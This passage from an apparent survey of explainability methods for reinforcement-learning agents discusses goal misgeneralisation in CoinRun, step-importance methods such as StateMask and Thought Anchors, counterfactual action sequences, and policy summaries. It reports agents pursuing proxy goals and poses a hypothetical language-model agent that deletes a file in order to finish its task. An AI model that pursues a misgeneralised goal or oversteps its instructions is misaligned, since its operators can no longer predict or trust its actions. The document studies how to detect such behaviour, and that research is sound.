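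Networks trained on this game may also differ in whether they detect the coin at all. Hilton and colleagues found a feature that responded to coins. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin. They let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and when its decision to ask relied on that internal state, it asked only after making a mistake. A network that doesn't detect the coin can't use a misplaced coin to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar.

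#### Keys that are worth nothing

A maze game from the same study is closer to policy C, because the agent must collect a key before it can open a chest. Only the chests give a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test levels there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

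Suppose a user had asked, during training, why the agent was going towards a key, and the answer was "Without that key there, it would have gone to the chest." That answer could have been true of an agent that collected keys in order to open chests and of one that collected them for their own sake. The two agents behave differently only when there are more keys than they need to open the chests.

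#### Wrong goal or poor play

A low score in a new environment may also mean that the agent has become incompetent, and a single action is rarely enough to tell which. Langosco and colleagues' definition compares how well a trajectory fits an agent with some goal with how well it fits a fixed rule without one. In their test on artificial gridworld trajectories, those that went straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for those that wandered at random unless they hit a memorised path. The method needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

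*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check, scoring the trained policies on the suspected wrong goal, which was never part of their training reward. Its results suggest that the policies with low scores on the intended goal could still competently pursue the suspected one.

### Experiments that separate goals

The strongest reply to the argument about rewards is that a user can change the environment and observe the agent again. In one of Amin and Singh's gridworlds, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be rewarded only for reaching x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. Rearranging the walls reveals that y has some value, and a further layout shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least 11. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of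 1 after 11 steps is worth as much as 0.48 after four, so this also gives a rough idea of y's value.

An experimenter who can set the transitions freely can do this systematically:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each experiment tests all pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. The worst state can be found in the same way.
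2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent changes its mind, which shows where the state lies between the two.

The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 are enough. When Amin and Singh used only a single maze of 100 squares with rewards between 0 and 10, their best estimates were wrong by more than 5 for at least one square on average. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a related result for agents that are also rewarded for varying their actions. Observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, reveals its rewards up to a constant.

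Both results assume that the agent acts optimally for its rewards in every new environment. A trained network keeps its old policy unless training continues, so after someone built the wall between cells 4 and 5, all three agents in the table of rewards would keep pushing right. Experiments on a fixed policy show how it responds to new states, and its "goal" is then a short description of those responses. That description may be enough for a safety test, but it can differ from the reward function the agent was trained on, as it did in CoinRun.

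Someone also has to think of the alternative goals before they can be tested. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Before that test, "it goes to the yellow line" described the agent's behaviour accurately, and nobody had needed to ask whether the colour or the shape mattered.

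Once researchers know which goals an agent might confuse, a little extra information can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents generalised much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company to produce two candidate reward functions from unrewarded test levels, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, which supplied the information the training levels had lacked. After further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

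Reading the policy can sometimes replace the experiment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains small decision trees directly as policies. In a gridworld with lava, inspecting the tree was enough to show that the agent had not learned the intended task, and the agent did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. This check can only conclusively rule a goal out, because a tree that never tests the goal's position can't be steering by it. It also requires access to the whole tree and a policy simple enough to be represented as one.

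Another possibility is to predict an agent's goal from its training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with more than 100 training set-ups and tested each in more than 250 new environments. It reports that a model of how training shapes the policy fits the agents' behaviour well. Such a model uses information about the agent's past that no explanation of its finished policy contains.

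### When the scores do depend on the environment

The scores are independent of the transition function only if the reference distribution is fixed in advance. SVERL instead weights states by how often the agent visits them, which depends on the environment. Suppose policy A starts every run in cell 3, with the coin in cell 1 or cell 5 equally often, and the run ends at the coin. In a dry corridor, the agent reaches cell 4 only when the coin is in cell 5. Its position there reveals where the coin is, so for "right" in cell 4 the position and the coin score 0.25 each.

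If cell 3 is icy, so that half of all moves from it go the wrong way, the agent visits cell 4 equally often with the coin on either side. Its position then gives no information about which side the coin is on, and the coin gets the full score of 0.5. The policy is the same in both corridors, so the scores differ only because the transition function does. SVERL's outcome scores depend on the environment even more directly, because they divide up an expected return.

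Working backwards from the scores to the environment is much harder. In cell 3, the coin scores 0.5 and the position 0 in both corridors, although a run takes two moves on the dry floor and an average of four with the ice. A policy that followed the coin only in cell 3, and always went right from cell 4 and left from cell 2, would also produce the same scores in the dry corridor. It differs from policy A only in states that neither policy visits in that corridor, but on the ice it would sometimes walk away from the coin.

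### The limit that survives

Anyone who has the complete policy and the transition function can simulate the agent from a given starting state to predict what it will probably do, and in what order, without knowing its goal. If the environment changes and the new transition function is known, they can run the simulation again. But an explanation of one action provides little of the information needed for the simulation.

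If a method's reference distribution or distance measure doesn't depend on the environment, the method gives the same explanation for any two policies that agree on every state it queries, whatever they do in other states and however their environments respond. Querying more states narrows down the policy, but even the complete policy contains no information about the transitions. The method also can't distinguish two reward functions with the same optimal policy, even if it queries every state. Distinguishing them requires having the agent learn again in a different environment or using information from outside the policy.

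A reader can still guess the goal, as with the keys and locks, and will often be right. But anyone who watched Langosco and colleagues' agent reach one coin after another during training would have wrongly guessed that the coins were its goal.

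## Explanations that cover several time steps

Some methods extend feature importance scores and counterfactual explanations to several time steps. They score the steps of a run instead of the features of a state, or they change a series of actions instead of a single input. Saulières found only 13 works that explain sequences. Of these, some need only recordings, while others need a simulator, a causal model or a hand-written list of concepts.

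### Which steps decided the final reward

The simplest way to find the important steps of a run is to use the agent's value function, for instance by looking for sharp changes in its estimates. But *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that these estimates don't always reflect how much a state matters for the final reward.

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead learn to predict the final reward from recordings of whole runs. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions from similar known cases. According to *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), their measure of similarity captures how time steps relate within a run and across runs. A simpler model then predicts the final reward and shows how important each time step is.

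Since EDGE works from recordings, it can't separate steps that caused the result from steps that only predicted it. In Pong, the moment when the ball passes the paddle predicts the lost point perfectly, but no action could have saved the point by then. Sources disagree about what EDGE explains. Cheng and colleagues say it must fit a new model for each new run, whereas *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a global explanation of the policy and credits a later method, AIRS, with scoring the steps of a given run.

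StateMask tests whether a step in a run was important by replacing the agent's action with a random one. If the final reward hardly changes, the step was unimportant. In Pong, an agent that has just hit the ball can move at random for a while without harm, but a random move just before the ball reaches its paddle will probably make it lose the point.

Testing every step separately would take many runs, so Cheng and colleagues train a second network, the mask, to do it for all states at once. At each step the mask outputs 0 or 1, and the action becomes

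$$a = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if the mask outputs } 0 \\ a_{\text{random}} & \text{if it outputs } 1 \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's own choice and $a_{\text{random}}$ is a different action drawn at random. If $\eta$ is the expected total reward, $\bar\pi$ the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with the mask applied, training minimises

$$\bigl|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar\pi)\bigr|$$

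The mask could achieve this by never randomising an action, so it must also randomise the action in at least a set share of the steps. After training, the probability that the mask would keep the original action in a state is that state's importance score.

This procedure uses only the agent's observations and its responses to queries, so it needs no access to the agent's weights or value function. The partly randomised agent has to be run many times, which makes a simulator almost unavoidable when real runs would be expensive or dangerous. Cheng and colleagues tested the procedure on ten tasks, from balancing a pole to StarCraft II, and report that it identified critical steps more accurately than earlier methods. They also used the scores to attack agents and to correct the agents' errors. *RICE* (2024) builds on the same scores to help agents whose training has stalled.

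The scores are harder to interpret when steps can substitute for each other. Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor starts in cell 2, the coin is in cell 5, and the run ends after five moves. The agent needs three moves to the right, and each move in the wrong direction adds two to that number. If we reverse only the first, second or third move, the agent still reaches the coin in time, so each move seems unimportant. If we reverse any two of them, it runs out of moves. A mask that has to preserve the reward can therefore reverse only one of the three, and the objective doesn't determine which. The same problem arose for classifiers with two interchangeable features.

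The result also depends on what counts as important. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) presents a method that scores each action by its effect on any condition the user chooses, such as whether the agent stays off the ice, whereas EDGE considers only the final reward. The method requires the user to know the transition function.

All these scores address the first of the four questions, but for moments instead of features. A high score just before the ball reaches the paddle shows that the agent's action at that moment decided the point, but not whether the agent was aiming for a corner or just trying to keep the ball in play.

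### Splitting the expected future by time step

Shapley values for an agent's return couldn't distinguish a reward of −1 followed by 9 from a reward of 9 followed by −1. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, keep the two rewards separate. Their method explains an action by what the agent can expect at each coming step. For an outcome $o$ that the user wants to follow, the expected outcome $h$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

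$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[o(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\bigr]$$

If the outcome is the reward, the discounted sum of these numbers gives back the action value:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h^\pi(s,a)$$

If the outcome is an event, such as picking up a passenger, $O_h^\pi$ is the probability that the event happens at step $h$.

#### One unit of fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues demonstrate this with a taxi that has a limited tank. The taxi receives a reward of 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for taking them to their destination. Every attempted move uses one unit of fuel and subtracts one point, and one move in ten fails because of traffic. Running out of fuel ends the run with a penalty of 100. The table compares two states that differ only in the fuel level. The present action is step 0.

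| Event | With 10 units of fuel | With 9 units of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | Only if traffic delays the taxi early | Steps 4 to 12 |
| Picking up the passenger | Steps 4 to 5 | Steps 18 to 23 |
| Reaching the destination | Steps 9 to 11 | Steps 23 to 29 |

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi goes straight for the passenger, and with 9 it goes to the petrol station first. A counterfactual state could reveal the same threshold, but the timetable also shows what the taxi will do on either side of it.

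The timetable doesn't show why the threshold lies there, but a reader who knows the rules can work it out roughly. The times imply that the direct trip takes eight successful moves. With 10 units, the taxi runs out only if at least three of ten attempts fail, which has a probability of 7%. With 9 units, two failures in nine attempts are enough, and the probability is 23%. The expected penalty is about 7 points with 10 units and 23 with 9. The detour adds about 14 actions and loses roughly a point for each, so it is worth making with 9 units but not with 10. This estimate ignores discounting and the chance to turn back, but it gives the right threshold.

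#### How the method learns, and how accurate it is

The program learns the expected discounted total over the next step, then over the next two steps, and so on, using each total to learn the next. Subtracting one total from the next and removing the discount gives the expected outcome at a single step. The program can learn from any runs that try every action often enough, so it can also predict what would follow an action the agent would not choose. It doesn't need a simulator or a known transition function, but someone has to define the events.

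Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact values over 10 training runs. The mean squared errors were below 0.001 for every event, which they take as evidence that the explanations are trustworthy. But most events have a probability near zero at most steps, which keeps the average error low. The largest single errors were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the agent chose, and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it did not choose. A user could therefore occasionally get a badly wrong timetable, most likely when comparing the agent's choice with an alternative. The taxi world is small enough that a table can list all its states, and nobody tested whether the timetables help people.

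The probabilities describe each step separately, so they may not show how often events occur together. Suppose refuelling at step 4 and picking up the passenger at step 6 each have a probability of 0.5. The timetable would be the same whether half of the runs contained both events and the rest contained neither, or every run contained exactly one of them.

Any finite timetable also leaves out everything after its last step. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the part of the value omitted after $H$ steps is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 30$, this bound is 74 out of a possible 100. The taxi's runs are short, so its timetable omits little, but a long task would need a long timetable.

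Of the methods in this section designed for agents like these, Temporal Policy Decomposition most directly answers the fourth question, what the agent will do next. Its answer holds only for the environment in which the program learned it. For example, a timetable learned on the CoinRun training levels would not have held after the coin moved.

### Comparing two courses of action

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. In 2018, van der Waa and co-authors proposed answering such questions by comparing the consequences of two policies. According to *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, the method constructs a policy that follows the user's suggestion (the "foil") and compares it with the learned policy (the "fact"). It shows the user what each policy would lead to, using concepts such as "the taxi is near the petrol station" instead of raw state features.

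Someone has to supply these concepts, and *Explainability in reinforcement learning* objects that the list becomes too long to make sense of in larger problems and that the method doesn't explain why the agent chose its action. The second objection seems only partly right. If the user's route would have ended with an empty tank, that is a good reason for the agent's choice, provided that its training penalised an empty tank, which the comparison doesn't show.

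Ruggeri and colleagues also object that the method needs a full model of the environment and shows only the most likely run under each policy. In the taxi example, the most likely direct trip has no traffic, but the probability that eight moves in a row succeed is only 43%. Most trips would therefore differ from the one shown, and the user would not see an empty tank or an unplanned stop for fuel.

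Their own method compares averages over all runs. In another state, the taxi moves south, and the user asks why it doesn't move east. After moving south, the taxi will most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and arrive at step 7, but the probability that it runs out of fuel at step 6 is about 0.5. After moving east, it refuels first. The two options carry similar risks of running out of fuel, but the route that starts east is longer, so moving south has the higher expected return.

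A user told only that south was better would not know that the preferred move fails about half the time, which matters when deciding whether to let the taxi drive. The comparison can also expose a badly chosen reward. An operator who finds the risk unacceptable can then raise the penalty and retrain the agent.

### Action sequences that would have ended better

After a failure, a user may want to know what the agent should have done differently. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* summarises an approach by Tsirtsis and co-authors that searches for the best alternative sequence differing from the original in at most $k$ actions. The limit keeps the explanation short. For the taxi, the explanation could be "if you had refuelled at step 4, you would have arrived".

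Even when only a few actions can change, there are many candidate sequences. With 20 steps and four possible actions at each, there are 1,140 ways to choose three steps and 27 ways to change the actions at those steps, which gives 30,780 sequences. Tsirtsis and co-authors avoid trying them all by working backwards from the end of the run and solving each subproblem only once.

The harder difficulty is that outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the taxi took one street at step 4 and got stuck in traffic at step 5. The transition function gives the probability of traffic on each street, but it doesn't determine whether the taxi would also have got stuck in this run if it had taken another street. Answering that requires a causal model with an assumption about how chance events are linked, and two models with the same probabilities can give different best alternatives.

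Gajcin and Dusparic handled chance differently in ACTER, a 2024 method that uses an evolutionary algorithm to find action sequences that prevent a failure. The search favours sequences that change little and succeed with high certainty even when chance events turn out differently. ACTER also returns several different sequences, for much the same reason that DiCE returns several loan applications. Testing these sequences also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

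These sequences give better advice than a single counterfactual state because they include the path to that state. They show how the agent could have avoided a bad result, but they don't explain how it chose its actions. If the trained policy would never refuel at step 4, a sequence that includes refuelling at that step describes the behaviour of a different policy. An agent with the wrong goal could also receive the same correction as one that pursues the right goal badly.

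### Alternatives that obey rules or a causal model

Changing one step can make the rest of a sequence impossible. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires every counterfactual to obey rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order. The method explains a classifier that predicts the outcome of a business process from the steps so far, so the sequence is the classifier's input rather than the behaviour of a policy.

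In their example, a customer applies to rent a flat. The agency runs an automatic check and then a manual one, phones the customer, accepts the application as valid, makes an offer and phones again. The customer books an appointment, and the classifier predicts that the negotiation will fail. An ordinary search might suggest doing the manual check first, but the agency never does this. The rule is

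$$(\neg\,\text{manual check})\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{automatic check}$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". A second rule says that the agency uses only one way of contacting a customer. A suggestion to replace the second phone call with a text message would break it. The search may suggest that the customer send the required documents instead of booking an appointment, since this breaks neither rule.

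Buliga and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes candidate sequences and keeps the best. One version never changes a step mentioned in the rules that determine which sequences are permitted. The other translates these rules into an automaton, whose states show which parts of the rules the sequence has fulfilled. It can replace a step with any other that leads to the same state. Buliga and colleagues prove that neither kind of change can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one.

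They tested the method on one synthetic and two real data sets about insurance claims and loan applications. The counterfactuals from an ordinary genetic algorithm already satisfied the rules in 80% to 99% of cases on average. The restricted search was slower in some settings, but often found counterfactuals much closer to the original. For one loan data set with rules that involved half of all possible activities, the average distance from the original was 0.09 for the first version and 0.60 for the ordinary algorithm.

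Much of this advantage follows from the restrictions, because a search that must leave many steps unchanged stays close to the original. Diversity fell from 0.61 to 0.11 in the same test. The changes also keep the sequence the same length, so they can't add a missing step. They can't replace every phone call with an email either, although the rules would allow it, because the first replacement alone leads to a different state of the automaton.

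The rules also describe only what is possible and don't predict whether the customer would have sent the documents after that phone call. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) uses a causal model to include such effects. The robots in the paper follow behaviour trees, diagrams that determine the order in which a robot checks conditions and carries out actions. The program builds the causal model from the tree and from what its designers know about the environment. To test a counterfactual, it changes one variable and recalculates the rest, as causal recourse does for a loan applicant.

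In one example, a robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. The person makes a mistake, and the robot ends the exercise. A carer asks why the robot didn't repeat the sequence. The program's answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. Because the program stores past states and decisions, the carer can then ask about earlier causes, including something the robot observed several steps before it acted. However, this method relies on decision rules that people wrote in a readable form. For a trained neural network, someone would first have to find such rules, and the causal model of the environment would still need the designers' knowledge.

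### Attributions over the course of training

An explanation may also cover the course of training. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tracked how agents' reliance on different objects changed during training. They computed saliency maps for the same set of game screens throughout and added up the scores of the pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball or the paddle. Because the screens stayed the same, any change in an object's share of the saliency had to come from the network's weights.

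In Breakout, the agents developed similarly at first, whichever learning algorithm trained them. The shares of the bricks and the displayed score fell, and those of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents began to play noticeably better. After that, the bricks' share climbed back to about 60% in deep Q-networks and a related type of agent, but stayed around 20% in two types of actor-critic agent.

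Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The two types of agent with the high share failed almost completely, while the other two played as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the surrounding wall did not measurably affect any of the four types. Scores in the normal game would not have revealed this weakness, because one of the fragile types scored about as well as the robust ones.

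The reason the bricks became so important is less clear. Beylier and colleagues attribute their importance partly to the stored experience that the fragile agents learn from. Another possible reason is that a deep Q-network's output mixes the choice of action with the expected return, and the number of bricks left helps to predict that return.

In a version of Pong with a second ball that never affected the reward, the maps gave this ball a smaller but persistent share of the importance. When agents could reach only one ball, they still sometimes chose the second. In another version, the second ball earned points for every rebound, and agents preferred it. The maps matched the agents' behaviour in both versions, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change the preferences.

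The evidence is weaker for a simulated arm that had to press one of four buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on sensing their own joints and muscles than on vision, while those trained with moving buttons relied more on vision. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the first group had overfitted to fixed positions. That is plausible, but comparing agents with different training doesn't show how the first group would have performed if the buttons had moved. The second group also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the first.

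Beylier and colleagues state that the shares alone can't establish whether a policy uses an object, so they added the behavioural tests. The shares also can't show that a change in reliance improved play. In Pong, the share of the agent's own paddle rose at about the time its results improved, but either could have led to the other, or a third change in the network could have caused both. Someone also has to choose the objects in advance, and relations such as the distance between the ball and the paddle are hard to label. The method shows when a reliance developed and can give early warning of failures, but identifying the purpose of that reliance still requires an experiment.

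### Steps in the runs of language-model agents

A language model that reasons before it answers also produces a sequence. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next piece of text, and the transition adds that piece to the end. This makes it unusually easy to run experiments that restart the model from any point, by giving it the text up to that point and letting it continue.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues used this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) to measure how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its final answer. The procedure for one sentence is as follows:

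1. Keep everything before the sentence and delete the rest.
2. Let the model continue from there 100 times and record the final answers.
3. Keep only the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original one. Otherwise, a mere paraphrase would make an important sentence look unimportant.
4. Compare these answers with the answers the model gives when the original sentence stays in place.

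The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers is the sentence's importance. Suppose the model answers correctly in 50% of the runs without the sentence and 90% of the runs with it. The importance is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

A sentence that lowered the rate from 50% to 10% would get the same score, so a reader has to look at the answers to tell whether a step helped or harmed.

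One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the binary form of the first 6 begins with a zero. The turning point is a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there. The calculations that follow are necessary, but the model will nearly always carry them out once it has this plan. Across problems, sentences where the model planned or reconsidered earlier work tended to matter more than those where it calculated.

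Resampling uses the same idea as StateMask, but its replacement is more realistic because it inserts something the model might well have written instead of a random action. However, the method measures the influence of the written text, and the model may have done part of its reasoning without writing it down. An earlier sentence also gets a low score if a later one would correct any mistake in it, like the moves in the corridor that the agent could get wrong without changing the outcome.

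#### The cost of long runs

Sampling 100 continuations for each of 150 sentences takes 15,000 continuations. An agent that writes code or uses websites can take thousands of steps. At 3,000 steps, the same procedure would need 300,000 continuations, and each might have to run to the end of the task. Taking fewer samples per step doesn't help much, because the estimates are already imprecise with 100, which give a standard error of five percentage points when the success rate is 50%.

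For a failed run, a binary search takes far less computation than testing every step. If the agent usually succeeds from the start but not from the last step, its chance of success must fall below 50% somewhere in between. Estimating that chance from the middle step shows which half to search next, and about 12 such tests, using 1,200 continuations in total, locate a step where the chance falls below 50% in a run of 3,000 steps. The search finds only one such step, though there may be others, and if the chance fell gradually, that step would have made little difference by itself.

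Restarting is also harder for agents that act outside their own text. If an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, the experimenter must restore the mailbox or disk as well as the conversation, which requires snapshots of the whole environment. These snapshots are equivalent to the simulator that RACCER and StateMask need.

An alternative that takes less computation is to have another language model read the record and name the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The task was to find the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. More recent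 models may well do better. Any model's answer is still a claim about what would have happened if that step had been different, and the way to check it is to correct the step and rerun the task from there.

Correctly identifying the decisive step does not establish what the agent was trying to do. If that step was deleting a file, the agent may have misread its instructions, or it may have understood them but put finishing the task first. Restarting the run just before the deletion, with the instruction stated more clearly, would help distinguish these two explanations.

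## Describing an agent's goals and strategy over whole runs

We can find the step that decided a run and still not know what the agent was trying to do, as with the language model that deleted a file. To help with this, some researchers show people selected clips of the agent's behaviour. Others split an action's value among the aims in the agent's reward, or describe its strategy in a logical formula.

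### Summaries of important moments

A *policy summary* is a short set of clips that shows how an agent acts in different situations. The choice of clips matters, because a video of a self-driving car on an empty motorway reveals little about how it would react to a pedestrian. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS, which looks for states where a wrong action would cost the agent a lot. The importance of a state $s$ is

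$$I(s) = \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

The HIGHLIGHTS program summarizes an agent's behaviour by running it many times and keeping the most important states, each with some of the steps before and after it. In its first experiments, it ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 steps each. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, which prevents the summary from filling up with nearly identical clips.

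The formula works less well when an agent has many actions. If four actions are worth 8, 7.9, 7.8 and 1, the state has an importance of 7, although choosing among the first three makes little difference. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, and some agents rarely use certain ones, so those agents' lowest value estimates may be arbitrary. For this game, Huber and colleagues subtracted the second-highest value instead of the lowest, which gives an importance of 0.1 in the example.

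That change can hide important states. If "left" and "up-left" both save Pac-Man from a ghost and every other action is fatal, the two best values are almost equal, so the state counts as unimportant. Both formulas also rely on the agent's own estimates. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous may give all its actions near a ghost similar values, so the summary could leave out the situations where it plays worst.

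### Summaries and saliency maps compared

Huber and colleagues tested whether such summaries help people, and whether saliency maps add anything. They recruited 133 people online and showed them videos of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent trained on the normal score. The second earned rewards only for power pills, which let Ms. Pac-Man eat ghosts for a while, and the third received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

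Two of the four groups watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and the other two watched clips drawn at random from recorded play. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps overlaid in green. All the videos hid the game's score.

Participants first chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining a point for each right object and losing one for each wrong object. Then they saw the agents in pairs and picked the one from each pair that should play on their behalf. Random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time on this second task.

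| Clips shown | Average object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more likely to name the objects that an agent's rewards had emphasised, so the clips helped them understand what the agent was trying to achieve. This improvement was significant both with and without saliency maps. The clips also helped people choose the better agent, but this difference was significant only between the groups without maps.

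The saliency maps made no significant difference on either task. With random clips, they may even have lowered the object score. The reported p-value of 0.965 comes from a test of whether the maps raised that score, and testing the same data for a decrease would give roughly 0.035. The researchers hadn't planned that second test, so its result is only suggestive.

The maps may have improved people's written descriptions of the strategies. Among those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. But most participants didn't mention the maps when justifying their answers. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread highlights as a sign of a good agent that considered a lot of information, when the agent had not learned what was important.

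Viewers of a summary have to infer the agent's goal themselves. Anyone who watched five well-chosen clips of the CoinRun agent on its training levels would still have concluded that its goal was to reach the coin.

### Putting the important steps into words

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents HEX-RL, an agent for text adventures that explains both single steps and whole runs in writing. The agent stores what it learns about the game world as short facts, such as "egg is interactable". To explain one step, it lists the facts its network weighted most heavily. For example, when it takes a jewelled egg from a nest, its explanation is that the egg is interactable.

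This explanation is no help with actions that pay off much later. In the game *Zork*, the player has to pick up a lamp early on, which earns no points, and needs it much later to get through a dark place. For explanations of whole runs, HEX-RL analyses hundreds of recorded games, working backwards from the goal:

1. It estimates how likely one step is to occur in a run, given that another occurs. Every run in which the agent opens the egg also includes taking the egg, so opening the egg becomes a candidate reason for taking it.
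2. A language model trained on transcripts of human players predicts what a player might do next. The program keeps a candidate reason only if its action is among these predictions.
3. The program keeps the remaining pairs of steps if they share an object or a place, or if the state has a reward or an extreme value estimate.

Peng and colleagues report that people unfamiliar with the games rated the agent's explanations significantly higher than those of strong alternatives, and that the agent played as well as the best comparable agents. They conclude that all three filters are necessary for coherent explanations of whole runs.

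However, high ratings don't show that the reasons are correct. The second filter favours reasons that would make sense for a human player, which probably makes the explanations more convincing whether or not the agent relied on those reasons. The first filter can also mislead, because it finds steps that occur together. If the agent opened a useless mailbox in every game, opening it would appear necessary for everything that came later.

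### Splitting an action's value by aim

Neither clips nor lists of steps show how an agent weighs one aim against another. *Reward decomposition* does this by splitting the reward into parts with names, $r = r_1 + r_2 + \dots$, and calculating an action value for each. Juozapaitis and co-authors used it in 2019 to explain, as Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) put it in *ASQ-IT*, how each part of the reward affects the agent's choice of action. Because the return is a sum of rewards, the action value splits in the same way:

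$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_k Q_{\pi,k}(s,a)$$

The agent that crossed the ice on its way to the lock had two aims, reaching the lock and avoiding accidents. Suppose again that the direct route takes 15 steps and the way round takes 17, the discount factor is 0.99, and the ice causes an accident once in 100 crossings. If the ice lies about halfway along the direct route, the values are as follows.

| First move | Reaching the lock | Avoiding accidents | Total |
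|---|---|---|---|
| Onto the direct route | 0.860 | −0.009 | 0.851 |
| Onto the way round | 0.843 | 0 | 0.843 |
| Difference | +0.017 | −0.009 | +0.008 |

The agent takes the direct route because the gain from arriving two steps earlier is about twice the expected loss from an accident. Neither importance scores nor a counterfactual state could show this preference for speed over safety. The table also shows how close the decision was, since the way round would have been better with an accident rate above about 1 in 54.

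All the parts must describe the same policy. An agent trained only to reach the lock might choose different moves later, and then its values would not add up to the total in the table. Someone also has to divide the reward into meaningful parts, and these can't include an aim that was never in the reward. In CoinRun, the only reward was for the coin, so there was nothing to split. The CoinRun critic's estimates also peaked at the end wall, although the actor went straight through it. Even a correct decomposition of a critic's estimates may therefore not describe what the actor does.

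Anderson and co-authors tested reward decomposition by asking people to describe how agents behaved. According to Huber and colleagues, people understood the agents significantly better with reward decomposition, alone or combined with saliency maps. Saliency maps alone had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

### Writing a strategy as a formula

Action values, even when split by aim, do not show the order in which an agent does things. Temporal logic does, using operators for time. If $a$ and $b$ are statements that are true or false at each step, the main operators are:

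- $\mathsf{F}\,a$: eventually $a$, meaning that $a$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\mathsf{G}\,a$: always $a$, meaning that $a$ is true now and at every later step.
- $a\,\mathsf{U}\,b$: $a$ until $b$, meaning that $b$ becomes true at some point and $a$ is true at every step before that.

With one key and one lock, the gridworld task is

$$\mathsf{F}\bigl(\text{key} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{open}\bigr)$$

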